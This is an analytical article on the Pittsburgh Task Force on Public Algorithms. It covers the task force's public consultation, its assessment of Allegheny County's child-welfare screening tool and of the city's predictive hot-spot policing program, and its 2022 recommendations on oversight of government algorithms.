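# The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms and its 2022 report

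## Who set up the task force and how it consulted the public

The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms was an independent group of academics, lawyers, advocates and foundation executives. It studied how the City of Pittsburgh and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use computer systems to help make decisions about residents. The University of Pittsburgh's Institute for Cyber Law, Policy, and Security (Pitt Cyber) hosted the task force. The group started work in January 2020 and published a report with seven nonbinding recommendations in March 2022.

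When the task force first met, Allegheny County's human services department had used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a model that scores reports of child maltreatment, for more than three years. Judges in the county consulted risk scores when deciding whether to hold defendants before trial. Pittsburgh police had tried sending patrols to places where a program predicted crime. Very few rules required the city or the county to tell the public about such systems or to let outsiders examine them.

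### Founding and funding

Pitt Cyber is a research institute where lawyers, policy researchers and technical researchers study networks, data and algorithms. David Hickton founded it in 2017, after six years as the chief federal prosecutor for western Pennsylvania. Its executive director, Beth Schwanke, had worked in human-rights law. In 2019 she brought Hickton the idea of a task force on government algorithms.

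According to a 2023 article in Pitt Magazine, the university's own publication, Schwanke was partly inspired by Safiya Umoja Noble, who argues in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) that search engines are not objective. Schwanke noticed that much less work had been done on the same kind of bias in systems run by government agencies. Hickton needed little persuading. As a prosecutor, he had been worried to see officials use historical zip-code data to predict who would reoffend.

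Pitt Cyber (2020) announced the task force on 22 January 2020, with Hickton as chair and funding from The Heinz Endowments. The Hillman Foundation also funded the work. The task force planned to hold public meetings in March and publish a report in the summer of 2021, but the pandemic disrupted the meetings. Hickton was also staff director of a congressional subcommittee on the coronavirus from May 2020 to June 2021, according to his Pitt Cyber biography, *David J. Hickton JD*. The task force finished the report some months late, and Hickton presented it to newspaper readers in an opinion piece, *Report for region* (2022), on 10 March 2022.

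On the day the task force launched, Hickton acknowledged that its suggestions would not bind local governments (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Pitt task force will examine algorithms used in local government*, 2020).

New York City had just finished a similar exercise. Its city council passed a law in 2018 that required the mayor to convene a task force and set six topics for it to advise on. Three city officials chaired the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019), and officials from the police, education and child-services departments were full members alongside outside experts. Pittsburgh's task force had no legal mandate and no government officials among its authors, though neither group's advice was binding.

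New York's task force had official standing, but it took nearly a year to hold its first public meeting, as StateScoop's *Pitt think tank to review ethics of algorithms in local governments* noted when it compared the group with Pittsburgh's. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reported that some members thought the city's reluctance to hand over a list of its systems hindered the whole process, and that the group never agreed on what an automated decision system was. Two of New York's outside members later helped Pittsburgh. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, spoke at one of its meetings, and Vincent Southerland, a law professor at New York University, commented on its draft report.

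### Members and government advisers

Reporters at the launch counted 22 members, but the final report lists 21. John Wallace, a University of Pittsburgh professor and pastor, may have left the task force, which would explain the difference. Taylor, in *Pitt creates task force to eliminate bias in municipal algorithms*, named him among the original members, but the final list omits him. The report's acknowledgments thank a John Wallace for advice and support.

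Nine of the 21 members held posts at the University of Pittsburgh, including Hickton, Schwanke and Pitt Cyber's policy director, Christopher Deluzio. Rosta Farzan and Yu-Ru Lin, also among the nine, are computing researchers who later helped run a county-wide survey on public algorithms. The task force also included Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers who writes about transparency in government algorithms. Other members included the president of the Urban League of Greater Pittsburgh, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Pennsylvania, and executives of two local foundations. LaTrenda Sherrill, a consultant who had been a deputy chief in the Pittsburgh mayor's office, led the public consultation. All members served as individuals, so their employers did not endorse the report.

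The city and county designated the seven members of a separate government advisory panel. They included Erin Dalton, who had led the AFST and became director of the county human services department during the project, and the county's chief public defender. Heath Johnson, who managed crime analysis for the police, and Chris Belasco, who managed data services for the city, were also members. The panel gave advice but did not sign the report. In *New task force to address bias*, Davis described the city, the county and Pitt Cyber as "teaming up", which makes the governments sound more like co-owners than they were.

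The task force was independent of government control, but two members already had ties to the AFST. Chouldechova had studied the tool alongside the team that built it, and another member had sat on the committee that chose that team. Hickton told StateScoop at the outset that the human services department's leadership in the area was "outstanding". The two members' ties, which the report discloses, gave the group knowledge it would have struggled to get otherwise. They are also relevant to how much weight to give the report's praise of the county.

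The advisers expected to gain from the arrangement. Dalton called the task force "an enabler of our work" in an interview with Lindstrom and Davidson (2020), in *Pitt cyber institute starts task force to study big data tools*. She suggested to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that the task force could set out protocols for agencies or propose a way for citizens to complain.

### What counts as a public algorithmic system

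The recommendations all depend on the term "public algorithmic system". It means a "system, software, or process that uses computation" to aid or replace government decisions, judgments or the carrying out of policies that affect people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. The definition mentions machine learning and artificial intelligence only as examples, so a simple points table on a computer can qualify as easily as a neural network.

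This definition is wider than the everyday meaning of "algorithm", a sequence of steps for doing a task. The task force thought that meaning too narrow because automated decisions combine human judgment, ordinary software and statistical models. On that view, anyone examining the AFST has to look at both the formula that produces the score and the call screener who reads it.

The task force took most of its definition from Rashida Richardson, a law professor who also spoke to the task force. In *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (2022), Richardson argues that poor legal definitions let harmful systems escape scrutiny. Some legislators define these systems in technical terms to exclude mundane software, but courts and agencies can misread the resulting language. Richardson proposes defining a system by what it does to people. The task force adopted the narrower of her two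 definitions almost word for word.

The main change was to add the phrase about machine learning, data processing and artificial intelligence. Nearly the same phrase appears in New York's 2018 law, which Richardson cites as an example of the technical approach she criticizes. The phrase only gives examples, so it doesn't narrow the scope, but an official reading quickly could wrongly conclude that an old-fashioned scoring sheet is exempt.

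The definition leaves out systems that private bodies use for their own purposes, such as an employer screening job applicants, a social media company or a private health insurer. It does cover a private product once a government relies on it, so an agency can't avoid the definition by buying from a vendor. The last part of the definition also excludes government software that has no bearing on anyone's rights or opportunities, such as a spreadsheet that tracks office supplies. A spreadsheet formula that weights the factors deciding who is eligible for a benefit, an example MuckRock gives, would be covered.

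The task force admitted that a definition this wide would cover systems nobody is worried about, and said scrutiny should rise with risk. A system for timing traffic lights can fall within the definition and need little more than public notice and a chance to comment, while a tool that influences who goes to jail would need much more. New York's group had complained that its broad statutory definition made it hard to tell which tools were covered, and it too proposed ranking systems by priority without changing the definition. Whittaker, who publicly dissented from parts of that process, disagreed that breadth had been the obstacle, because she thought a system's context and purpose should determine whether it was covered.

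One advantage of Pittsburgh's approach is that an agency cannot avoid the whole framework by arguing over terminology. It can still argue about risk, and the outcome determines how much work it has to do.

### The public meetings

The task force planned four initial meetings for the spring of 2020. It held two in person in Pittsburgh's Homewood neighborhood before Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order, then moved online.

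| Event in 2020 | Attendance |
| --- | --- |
| Two meetings in Homewood, one for leaders of organizations (more than 100 invited) and one for the public | 47 in total |
| Online workshop at the University of Pittsburgh's Diversity Forum | Slightly more than 100 |
| Episode of a Facebook Live series by 1Hood Media for Black residents of Pittsburgh | More than 18,000 views |
| Online monthly meeting of Lawrenceville United, a neighborhood group | 10, with about 20 more watching on Facebook |

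Excluding Facebook Live views, the total is about 180 people, which fits the "nearly 200" that Pitt Magazine reported. Pitt Cyber's *Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms Community Meetings* lists ten other sessions with neighborhood and other groups, one of them postponed, that do not appear in the report's account of the consultation.

Organizers began by asking people to define "algorithm" anonymously through an online tool. Most answers involved advanced math or science. The organizers then explained how algorithms work and asked what reassured people about the systems that the police, the courts and the human services department were using, what concerned them, and what needed refining. The views in the report therefore came from people who had just been briefed. Sherrill intended this. She believes communities get too little credit, mostly because they lack information.

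Residents repeatedly raised the purpose of these tools. They saw government using data to find people to punish, and wanted it to use the same data to find places that lacked services. If a program marks a neighborhood as a hot spot for crime, they argued, the city should send resources there. Several thought algorithms should not be used for predictive policing at all. Residents were more divided on the bail tool. They thought it could curb subjective bias and the influence of police and prosecutors, but they objected that it counted age, address and employment against people and ignored why someone had missed a court date. They also wanted to know what specific problem the AFST solved and whether its data were accurate.

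Participants also wanted officials to come to the community when a problem first arises, before anyone has settled on an algorithm as the solution, and to hold public hearings before deploying one. One participant asked, "When the algorithms go wrong, who is at fault?" Participants suggested an independent board of experts to review tools for appropriate use and training, and monthly reports on successes, failures and corrections. The task force did not recommend either one in that form.

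Accounts of the public's mood differ. Schwanke had imagined that the report might call for an outright ban, and told Pitt Magazine she was heartened to find people willing to accept algorithms if governments used them responsibly. A newspaper reporter at one of the Homewood meetings found several dozen people who were generally skeptical that the tools could ever be free of bias, according to Government Technology's *Task Force Examines Whether Local Gov Algorithms Can Be Fair*. Sherrill's summary, an appendix to the report, is harsher than the main text. In it, participants say government algorithms tend to produce bad results through deliberate bias or negligence.

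The participants, fewer than 200 people, cannot represent a county of more than a million, and they were not a random sample. The task force invited leaders of organizations, drew others through social media, and met more than half of the participants at a university event that included university officials and people from outside Pennsylvania. Meetings like these can bring up objections that officials had not thought of, especially from the communities that the systems affect most, and these did so reasonably well. They can't show how common those objections are, and Sherrill's summary does not give the number of people who held each view.

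### The county survey

A separate survey comes closer to answering that. Lin, Schwanke, Farzan and colleagues (2023) questioned residents online between 15 April and 4 May 2021 for *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County*. They emailed 7,982 people on a University of Pittsburgh registry of residents who had agreed to take part in research, and 1,566 completed the survey, a response rate of 19.6%. (Elsewhere the researchers give the number as nearly 1,500.) They weighted the answers so that the sample matched census figures for the county's adults by age, gender, ethnicity, education and income.

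Because the registry consists of volunteers, the researchers gave no margin of error. Weighting can correct for having too few older or less educated respondents, but not for the possibility that people who sign up for university research think about data differently than people who don't. About a fifth of the people in the registry could not take part because they had no email address on file. That group was older, less educated and more often African American.

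Only 8% of respondents said they knew of any algorithm that the city or county used to make decisions, and another 25% were unsure. But when the researchers listed local systems and asked which ones people had heard of before the survey, 52% picked smart traffic lights and 29% picked predictive policing. Only 34% recognized nothing on the list, so perhaps two-thirds of residents had heard of at least one of these systems, and many of them either did not think of it as an algorithm or could not recall it unprompted. Awareness of the other tools, including those for child welfare and bail, was much lower. People who dealt with a local government service were 2.8 times as likely to know of a public algorithm as people who did not.

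Among survey respondents, 73% were concerned that little is disclosed about how the algorithms work. 65% were concerned about the lack of public involvement, and the same share were concerned that police or outside parties could access the data. These numbers are probably a little high, because respondents agreed or disagreed with statements that began "I am concerned", and some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey.

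The differences between uses of algorithms are harder to dismiss, because respondents answered the same question about each use. Of the respondents, 71% approved of governments using algorithms in transportation, 55% in public health, 37% in criminal justice, and 37% in social services. More than half disagreed that there was enough transparency and accountability in either government's use of algorithms. These results are roughly what the meetings would suggest, and they give some support to the idea of scrutinizing riskier uses more closely.

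Non-White respondents were also more likely to strongly oppose government use of algorithms. Between 17% and 21% of them, depending on the group, strongly disagreed that governments should use algorithms in criminal justice, compared with 7% of White respondents. For public housing, the figures were 11–15% and 4%.

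## What the task force found in two local systems

The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms looked at how agencies had introduced their systems: whom officials consulted, what they published, and whether they let outsiders review the work. It did not audit any system or set out to test whether a model was accurate or fair.

The task force described two systems at length and based its recommendations on the comparison between them. It admired how the county human services department had introduced the AFST, and it treated the police hot-spot program as a warning. Much of its advice is for other agencies to act more like the department. It also named about a dozen other systems, including a bail tool that the county's courts have used since 2007, but gave most of them only a sentence or so.

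### How the AFST works

The county has used the AFST since August 2016. The department developed it with a team from Auckland University of Technology, led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan. A report of maltreatment, which the county calls a referral, goes through these steps:

1. Someone calls the county's hotline, and a call screener records the allegation.
2. The AFST gathers hundreds of data elements about each person involved from the county's Data Warehouse, a database that combines records from many public services. The model uses child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioral-health and birth records.
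3. The model turns these data into a Family Screening Score. A higher score means a greater estimated chance that the child will be removed from home within two years.
4. The screener and the screening supervisor see the score. Investigators and courts do not.
5. If the score reaches the "mandatory screen-in" threshold, the county must investigate. Below it, the screener weighs the score against everything else known about the family, then opens an investigation ("screens in") or declines to ("screens out").

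The word "mandatory" may be a little too strong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes guidelines that "strongly encourage" investigating the highest-scoring cases, which suggests that staff had some discretion to decline.

The county defends predicting a child's removal from home on the grounds that a judge decides it, with lawyers representing the parents, the child and the county. The county says this makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the child-welfare system. But the independence is only partial, because investigators gather much of what a judge hears, and a family that nobody investigates is unlikely to reach court. Removal is also only a proxy for maltreatment, since some mistreated children stay at home.

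*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a related tool in another county, cites an internal 2019 Allegheny County report that put the AFST's accuracy at 0.72 on a standard measure called AUC. This means that if you compare a child who was later removed from home with one who was not, the model gives the first child the higher score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for sorting a long queue of calls, but the score can still often be wrong about an individual family.

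The county built the tool because screeners were making inconsistent decisions with little time and too much data. It cannot investigate every referral, and an analysis found that before the AFST, screeners had screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. These figures depend on who decided which cases were high-risk. If the analysts used a statistical model to rank past cases, which seems likely, the figures measure how often screeners disagreed with the model, not how often they were wrong. A screener may have had good reason to disagree, for example if a caller reported something alarming about a family with a clean record.

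### What the reviews found

The task force was most impressed by the scrutiny that the county had arranged for its own tool.

| Review or consultation | Who carried it out | Main finding, as the task force reported it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical analysis | Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill | None given; the county published a reply |
| Process evaluation | Hornby Zeller Associates | None given |
| Impact evaluation | Stanford University | Smaller gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case; more children identified as needing help; no fall in repeat referrals of children screened out |
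| Comparison with hospital records | The county, with data from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh | Children with higher scores had more hospital visits for injuries, including abusive injuries, and for suicide |
| Six project meetings | The county | None given |

The gaps in the last column matter for anyone using the AFST as a model. The task force praised the county for commissioning an ethical analysis and a process evaluation, but did not report what either concluded. The ethical analysis was well timed, though. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) confirms that it came before the county deployed the tool.

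The Stanford results were mixed. The evaluators found no decrease in how many children came back to the county's attention after screeners set aside a call about them. A decrease would be expected if the AFST had helped screeners choose which calls they could safely set aside.

The hospital comparison answers a real objection, because doctors' injury records do not depend on the county caseworkers' decisions. The task force called it an "external validation", but only the data were external, since Vaithianathan, the published study's lead author, had led the development team.

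The county also opened only three of its six public meetings to the community. The first three, held early on, were for funders and "key external stakeholders". The county then invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU, to the open meetings. The task force didn't mention any changes that the county made as a result.

Still, the county did all this when almost no rules required it, and it published a full list of the model's predictors. It later did much the same for Hello Baby, a program that uses a predictive model to offer services to families with infants. For Hello Baby, it published two ethical reviews and its response to them.

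### Does the praise hold up?

Some of the people most involved with the AFST also had ties to the task force. They included Chouldechova, who had studied the tool; Dalton, who had led it; Vaithianathan, who gave the task force a presentation; and one of Dalton's data architects, who sat on the government advisory panel. The member who had helped choose the Auckland team told her colleagues that she had tried to center the choice on "race, bias, and [the department's] history."

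None of this shows that anyone slanted the findings, but the task force's published account includes no critic's view of the AFST. An endnote on predictive policing refers readers to "a critical perspective". The report has no similar note for the child-welfare tool, even though Virginia Eubanks had argued in *Automating Inequality* that such tools oversample the poor. The task force cited her book only in a general note on what can go wrong with algorithms.

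As an example of unrepresentative data, the task force also asked readers to imagine a system that used health records from public programs such as Medicaid but not from private insurers. This was close to Eubanks's point, but the task force did not apply it to the AFST, whose behavioral-health data had roughly that problem. A family that pays for therapy through an employer's insurance has fewer records in the Data Warehouse than a family on Medicaid. The county knew this and had reportedly reached an agreement with UPMC, a large local hospital and insurance company, to add private data.

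Criticism grew after the task force finished. According to Pitt Magazine, the Associated Press reported that in its first year the AFST had flagged a disproportionate number of Black families for neglect compared with white families. The US Justice Department raised concerns that the tool might do the same to families with disabilities. The behavioral-health records could plausibly have that effect, since they can show a parent's psychiatric treatment. By 2023, the magazine reported, the county's human services department had monitored and adapted the tool and had pledged to respond to the criticisms, but its response is hard to judge without knowing what it changed.

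The racial finding and the Stanford evaluation can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Stanford measured what happened to families after screeners had seen the score and made their decisions. Research summarized in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) looked at the decisions that the AFST's predictions would have produced. It found that those decisions were racially biased and that workers had reduced the bias by overriding mistakes. This suggests that much of the fairness came from the screeners, and that a mandatory threshold, which limits their discretion, could make outcomes less fair.

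Screeners did this with minimal information from the county about how the AFST worked, according to another study in the same summary. They considered the tool unreliable because it sometimes behaved unexpectedly, and they made a kind of group game of figuring it out. The task force's praise for transparency applies to what the county told the public, and county staff may have known less about the tool than someone who had read the county's website carefully.

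Risk scores probably influence workers more in some places than in others. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to match a score. This is a reason to doubt that any such tool changes practice as much as its supporters or critics expect, though it is not evidence about Allegheny County.

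The AFST outlasted the controversy by at least a few years. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes it as implemented by the county and still predicting foster placement within two years. The paper is about anticipating harms at the design stage, so it is weak evidence about day-to-day use. It is unclear whether the county has altered or retired the tool in 2026.

### How the hot-spot program worked

The Pittsburgh police began the hot-spot program in 2017 with the city's technology department and Metro21, a research institute at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) describe how they divided the city into a grid and predicted where homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults would occur in the coming week, excluding domestic incidents.

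They chose their methods by testing ten candidates on five years of records, covering 206,150 crime incidents and about a million 911 calls. Two methods went into use:

- For "chronic" hot spots, where violence persists for years, the researchers simply averaged each cell's serious violent crimes over the previous 12 months. Nothing more complicated did better.
- For "temporary" hot spots, they trained a small neural network to predict how far a cell would rise above its own one-year average. These places changed often, and over a year they covered 9% of the city's area, against 1.8% for the chronic ones. The researchers wanted that spread, partly so that patrols would not keep returning to the same few blocks.

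Each of the city's six police zones received three hot spots of each kind every week, or 36 in all. Officers patrolled them on foot or by car between calls. They targeted 45 minutes a day at each hot spot and averaged 35.5.

The task force greatly understated the size of a hot spot. It quoted a magazine article that described hot spots as "500 sq. ft. areas", about the size of a studio apartment. Each cell was actually 500 feet on a side, which is 250,000 square feet, or nearly six acres. To residents, that meant police patrolling a few blocks rather than watching one storefront. The researchers' statement that 36 hot spots covered 0.5% of the city makes sense only at the larger size.

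The data also depend more on where police patrol than the developers suggest. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project* states that the model used offense data only for "crimes with victims". But the inputs that Fitzpatrick and colleagues list for the temporary model include public drunkenness, disorderly conduct and liquor violations. Police tend to record more of these offenses where they already patrol, so the data can steer patrols back to the same places. The researchers knew about this feedback problem and reduced the risk by excluding arrests and drug offenses and by predicting only serious violence, which victims usually report wherever the police are.

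### The field experiment

The researchers tested the program for 12 months from November 2017. They split each police zone into halves similar in area and history of violent crime. Police received the predicted hot spots for one half, chosen at random for the first week, and the halves swapped every week after that. The researchers withheld the predictions for the other half and used those places as controls, where officers worked as usual. Hot spots that police knew about got an average of 12.9 patrols a week, compared with 1.9 for controls.

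| Serious violent crimes over the year | Control hot spots | Patrolled hot spots | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronic | 80 | 61 | 23.8% |
| Temporary | 15 | 10 | 33.3% |
| All | 95 | 71 | 25.3% |

This is a good design because the weekly swap meant that no neighborhood went the whole year without extra patrols, and it made lasting differences between the two groups unlikely. Only foot patrols made a measurable difference, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no sign that crime had moved to nearby areas.

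However, the 24 crimes prevented amount to only 1.6% of the city's serious violent crime that year. The larger percentage for temporary hot spots comes from a difference of only five crimes. Route Fifty's *One City Rejected a Policing Algorithm* (2020) reported this as a 34% drop across hot spots in general.

The overall result is also less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The regressions make it look very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but they pool the hot spots with hundreds of thousands of weekly observations from places with almost no crime, which probably makes the estimates look too precise. A rough calculation from the variation in the hot spots alone puts the margin of error on the 24-crime difference at about 25 crimes either way. The patrols probably worked, but one year of data isn't enough to be sure.

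The experiment provides less evidence about harm. Police analysts counted four arrests during or just after more than 24,000 patrols, which is strong evidence against the fear that officers would flood these areas and arrest people for minor offenses. The analysts did not count stops or searches, and nobody asked residents how they felt about the patrols. Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledged that cities would need further studies of relations between police and residents, and recommended that an independent organization measure the effects of any permanent program.

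### Secrecy and suspension

Task force members disagreed about whether the program was any good. Several found the early results compelling and thought the predictions were probably better than the judgment officers had relied on before. Others had significant concerns about the data. Although residents had objected to predictive policing, the task force did not rule out that an informed public would have supported this program.

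All the members agreed that the policing program's secrecy justified suspending it. They found no outside review and no attempt to consult or inform the public before police started using the predictions. City websites did not mention the program. When one of the researchers sent papers and the experiment's data to the task force in March 2021, the team still lacked police permission to share the historical records behind the models. So the public knew least about the program that had a controlled experiment. A published ethical review would have let people debate the predictions before patrols began, though it would not have improved them.

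The task force wrote to Mayor Bill Peduto on 16 June 2020, during the national protests over racism in policing. It objected to the lack of transparency and consultation and urged him to keep the program suspended. Peduto replied on 20 June, in a letter misdated 16 June, that he shared the group's concerns about the potential for such programs "to exacerbate implicit bias and racial inequities in our communities". He added that hot spots might benefit from a social worker or an outreach team instead of traditional policing, which was close to what residents had asked for. Carnegie Mellon held a public session about the project on 26 June, about six months after the project had ended.

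The program was already on pause when the letters were sent. It had been paused since December 2019, when the research project and its funding ended, and the university had stopped sharing data with the police. The task force obtained a public commitment from the mayor not to restart it. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law, where Goodman works, wrongly credits the task force with advising against the system before the city adopted it, and says the city "did not implement it". Police had used the predictions across the whole city for about two years.

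The suspension appears to have lasted. PublicSource, a local news outlet, described the program as part of the city's past in an article written after Peduto left office at the end of 2021. There is no sign that the city has revived it, though no official statement from 2025 or 2026 confirms this. The legal barrier to a revival is modest. TribLive reported that in September 2020 the city council passed a bill requiring its approval before police buy new predictive policing programs. The police acquired the hot-spot program for free, so a rule about purchases might not have covered it.

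## What the report asks governments to do

The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms made seven recommendations to local governments:

1. Encourage meaningful public participation, in proportion to a system's risk.
2. Involve the public in plans for a system, from the earliest stages through later changes.
3. Use third-party reviews when a system might be higher risk.
4. Build a check for algorithms into procurement.
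5. Require agencies to publish information about their systems on a public website.
6. Avoid facial recognition and related systems.
7. Evaluate how well the recommendations work.

The report added some best practices, including contract terms for vendors. The recommendations aren't numbered in the order an agency would need them. Officials first have to decide whether they want an algorithm at all, and then assess how risky it is, because the risk determines most of what they should do next.

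A city might use a model to rank commercial buildings for fire inspection, and a county might use a score to estimate how likely defendants are to miss court or commit a crime if a judge releases them before trial. The region already has tools of both kinds, but these two examples are hypothetical, and the task force did not rate either.

### Does the agency need an algorithm?

The task force wants an agency to compare a proposed system with the human process it would replace or support, and then weigh the expected benefits against the likely problems. The agency should be able to show that the system does at least as well as people. The task force cites Michigan's unemployment agency as a warning. The agency replaced staff with software that looked for benefit fraud, and between 2013 and 2015 the software falsely flagged more than 40,000 people. The state fined people, garnished their wages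 and seized their tax refunds.

The comparison is fairly easy for the fire model. Inspectors could visit some buildings chosen using the model and some from the usual schedule, then count the serious violations in each group. The pretrial score is harder to test, because nobody can observe whether the people a judge detained would have come back to court.

Someone also has to decide how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime, and that choice is easy to miss when a programmer makes it. Philadelphia's probation department had a model that treated missing a future violent offender as 2.6 times as bad as wrongly labeling someone dangerous. Officials changed the ratio after examining it.

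The task force did not say how to measure "better", and it did not list the results of the comparison among the things to tell the public. An agency that has already settled on a tool could choose a measure that favors it, and residents might not know.

### Rating the risk

To rate risk, the task force suggested a framework by Gretchen Greene, a Harvard fellow who also commented on its draft. Greene defines risk as "the likelihood of causing serious harm through discrimination, inaccuracy, unfairness or lack of explanation". Her framework has five questions, which might have these answers for the two hypothetical systems:

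| Greene's question | Fire-inspection model | Pretrial risk score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much does it use citizens' data? | A little; mostly building records | A lot, including criminal history |
| Can people opt out? | No | No, and answers in an interview could incriminate them |
| Does it use data on legally protected groups, or proxies for them? | Slightly; location can stand in for race | Yes; address and arrests can stand in for race |
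| How serious is the worst harm? | Deaths in a building that ranked too low, with the model as an indirect cause | The government jails someone who should have gone home |
| How hard is it to challenge? | Hard for tenants, who may not know about the ranking | Hard, especially in the short time before a bail hearing |
| Overall (illustrative) | Low to middling | High |

The task force supported its answer about arrests with University of Pittsburgh research that found similar rates of drug use among Black and white people, although police in the city arrested Black adults for drug violations at four times the rate of white adults.

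The pretrial score is clearly high risk, and Greene puts criminal justice at the top of her scale. The fire model's risk is less clear. Greene lists fire-code inspections in the third of four columns, next to criminal justice, but rates the worst harm from scheduling restaurant inspections as low. A missed fire hazard can kill people, so the fire model is more like her example of landslide detection. She gives landslide detection a high score for harm but still places it toward the low-risk end, so her placements aren't simply totals of her answers.

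The task force told agencies that they need not follow the questions rigidly, and it set no threshold for "higher risk". A fire department could in good faith rate its model as higher or lower risk, and the rating determines whether it should pay for outside reviews. Agencies rate their own systems, so they have a reason to choose the lower rating. The task force encouraged them to consult the public about the level of risk, but this would help more if it had also asked them to publish the rating and their reasons.

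### Checking purchases

Agencies can buy algorithms without meaning to, because vendors increasingly include them in other software. Schwanke said many agencies were "just procuring algorithms off the shelf" without training people properly, according to the trade publication GCN.

The task force recommends adding a question about algorithms to the checklists that procurement staff already use. Staff would also look for any planned use of public data that suggests an algorithm is involved. In Pittsburgh, every procurement contract goes to the city council after an agency has chosen a vendor. The task force wants the check to happen before the contract reaches the council, so that council members and residents know whether it involves an algorithm.

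This advice is firmer in some versions than in others. The full recommendation is to "integrate algorithmic review into procurement processes", but the executive summary says only that procurement "could include" a review. In a separate two-page summary, the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms tells governments to "assess" whether a planned purchase might include an algorithm. An official who read only the executive summary could easily think the review was optional.

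When an agency works with a vendor, the task force says its contract should do at least four things:

- require that the system is auditable
- keep the government's ownership of its data, and its access to them
- require the vendor to generate appropriate records
- limit the vendor's claims of trade secrecy

These terms may be the most practical advice in the report, because a signed contract binds the vendor even though the recommendations do not bind an agency. The vendor still owns the system under these terms, so an agency that finds a flaw in an audit may not be able to order a change.

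A procurement check would probably catch the fire model if it came as a feature of new inspection software. It could miss the pretrial score if court staff built it, as Allegheny County's courts did with their own tool. It could also miss free tools like the hot-spot program, though the task force also advised checking data-sharing agreements, which might have caught it.

The task force says agencies should disclose new uses of existing software, which it calls "mission creep," as they would a new system. Courts elsewhere, for example, have used scores designed for pretrial detention to help set sentences, which the developers never intended. The task force also wants agencies to put someone in charge of algorithms and to train employees in what each system is for and how reliable it is.

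### Telling and involving residents

When an agency plans to develop, buy or deploy a system, it should notify the public and government leaders. The task force suggests six items for the notice:

- what the system is and what it is for
- the data it relies on
- the intended outcomes and benefits
- how it changes or replaces the existing process
- likely or potential social, racial and economic harms, and effects on privacy, that the agency should mitigate
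- any funders outside government

Both hypothetical systems would need this notice. The task force offers the six items as examples, so an agency could leave out an awkward one and still say it had followed the advice. The list also omits error rates and a deadline for comments. Because the notice covers plans, a tool already in use would not need one until the agency made a substantive change to its data, technical measures or process.

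After the notice, how much a government should consult the public depends on the system's risk. For the lowest-risk systems, the task force thinks it is usually enough to publish the information and give people a simple way to comment. If the fire department rated its model as low risk, it could stop there. For the pretrial score, a comment form would be "insufficient". The courts should consider every way of reaching people, including public forums and advertising, and concentrate on the communities the score would affect most. They should ask whether residents want the system at all, and keep consulting them after it is running.

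Consultation can still go wrong. Boston's public schools consulted families about an algorithm that would improve bus routes, but did not explain clearly how it would change school start times. Families objected strongly. Goodman, a task force member, wrote that the schools should have let them try out the model. For agencies that want to do better, the task force recommended New Zealand's guidelines on earning public consent for data use, and a study that held workshops with people affected by child-welfare services. (Chouldechova, another member, co-wrote the study with Vaithianathan, who led the AFST's development.)

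The task force did not say what an agency should do when residents oppose a system. An agency could hold forums on the pretrial score, hear mostly objections, and adopt it unchanged without violating any specific recommendation.

### Third-party reviews

For a higher-risk system, the agency should obtain and publish an ethical review, a process review and an impact evaluation, as the county human services department did for the AFST. The process review should cover how the agency planned the system and how staff later used it. The agency can add a data-science review of privacy, security and ways someone could subvert the system. Reviewers should have no vested interest in the system.

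The pretrial score would need all three. The fire model might need none, although the wording is confusing. The recommendation's title limits reviews to systems that "might be higher risk", but the text lists the three as things to obtain "for each algorithmic system". The task force almost certainly meant each higher-risk system, since its whole approach is to match scrutiny to risk.

Under the recommendation, the agency would plan the reviews well before launch, partly so that it can fix problems in time. But the recommendation does not call for delaying a launch until the reviews are finished, or for responding to what reviewers find. The agency also picks the reviewers and presumably pays them. Even careful analysts can disagree about a tool like the pretrial score. When ProPublica reported that a risk score used in a Florida county was biased against Black defendants, the company behind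 the score published its own study disputing this. An agency choosing between those two groups of analysts could predict fairly well what its review would conclude.

The report recommends neither the expert board nor the monthly reports that residents had asked for, though both would have been stronger measures. A permanent board could have examined systems that agencies preferred not to submit for outside review, and corrected self-serving risk ratings. The task force did not explain why it left the board out, but the reason may be that a board would have needed a budget and some legal authority.

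### The registry and the one-year evaluation

Every system should then appear in a public online registry that gives the information from the notice in plain language and lists a contact at the agency. The task force also suggested placing printed copies in public libraries for people without internet access. It planned a prototype website for the city and county to build on.

Both hypothetical systems would go in the registry, whatever their risk. The registry is also the main way people would learn about systems that predate the recommendations. Its weakness is that readers couldn't tell if a system were missing, for example if the police department did not list a program like the hot-spot predictions.

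Finally, the report asks governments to evaluate the recommendations after a year of using them, through a deliberative body inside or outside government. The task force defends its voluntary approach here, saying that if the recommendations fall short, there may be public support for "more robust and mandatory regulation".

Starting with voluntary rules was reasonable because, as the task force said, there was no proven local model to copy. But the year begins only when a government adopts the recommendations, so a government that ignored all seven would never reach the evaluation meant to reveal the problem. The task force also did not name anyone to carry out the evaluation or say what would count as falling short.

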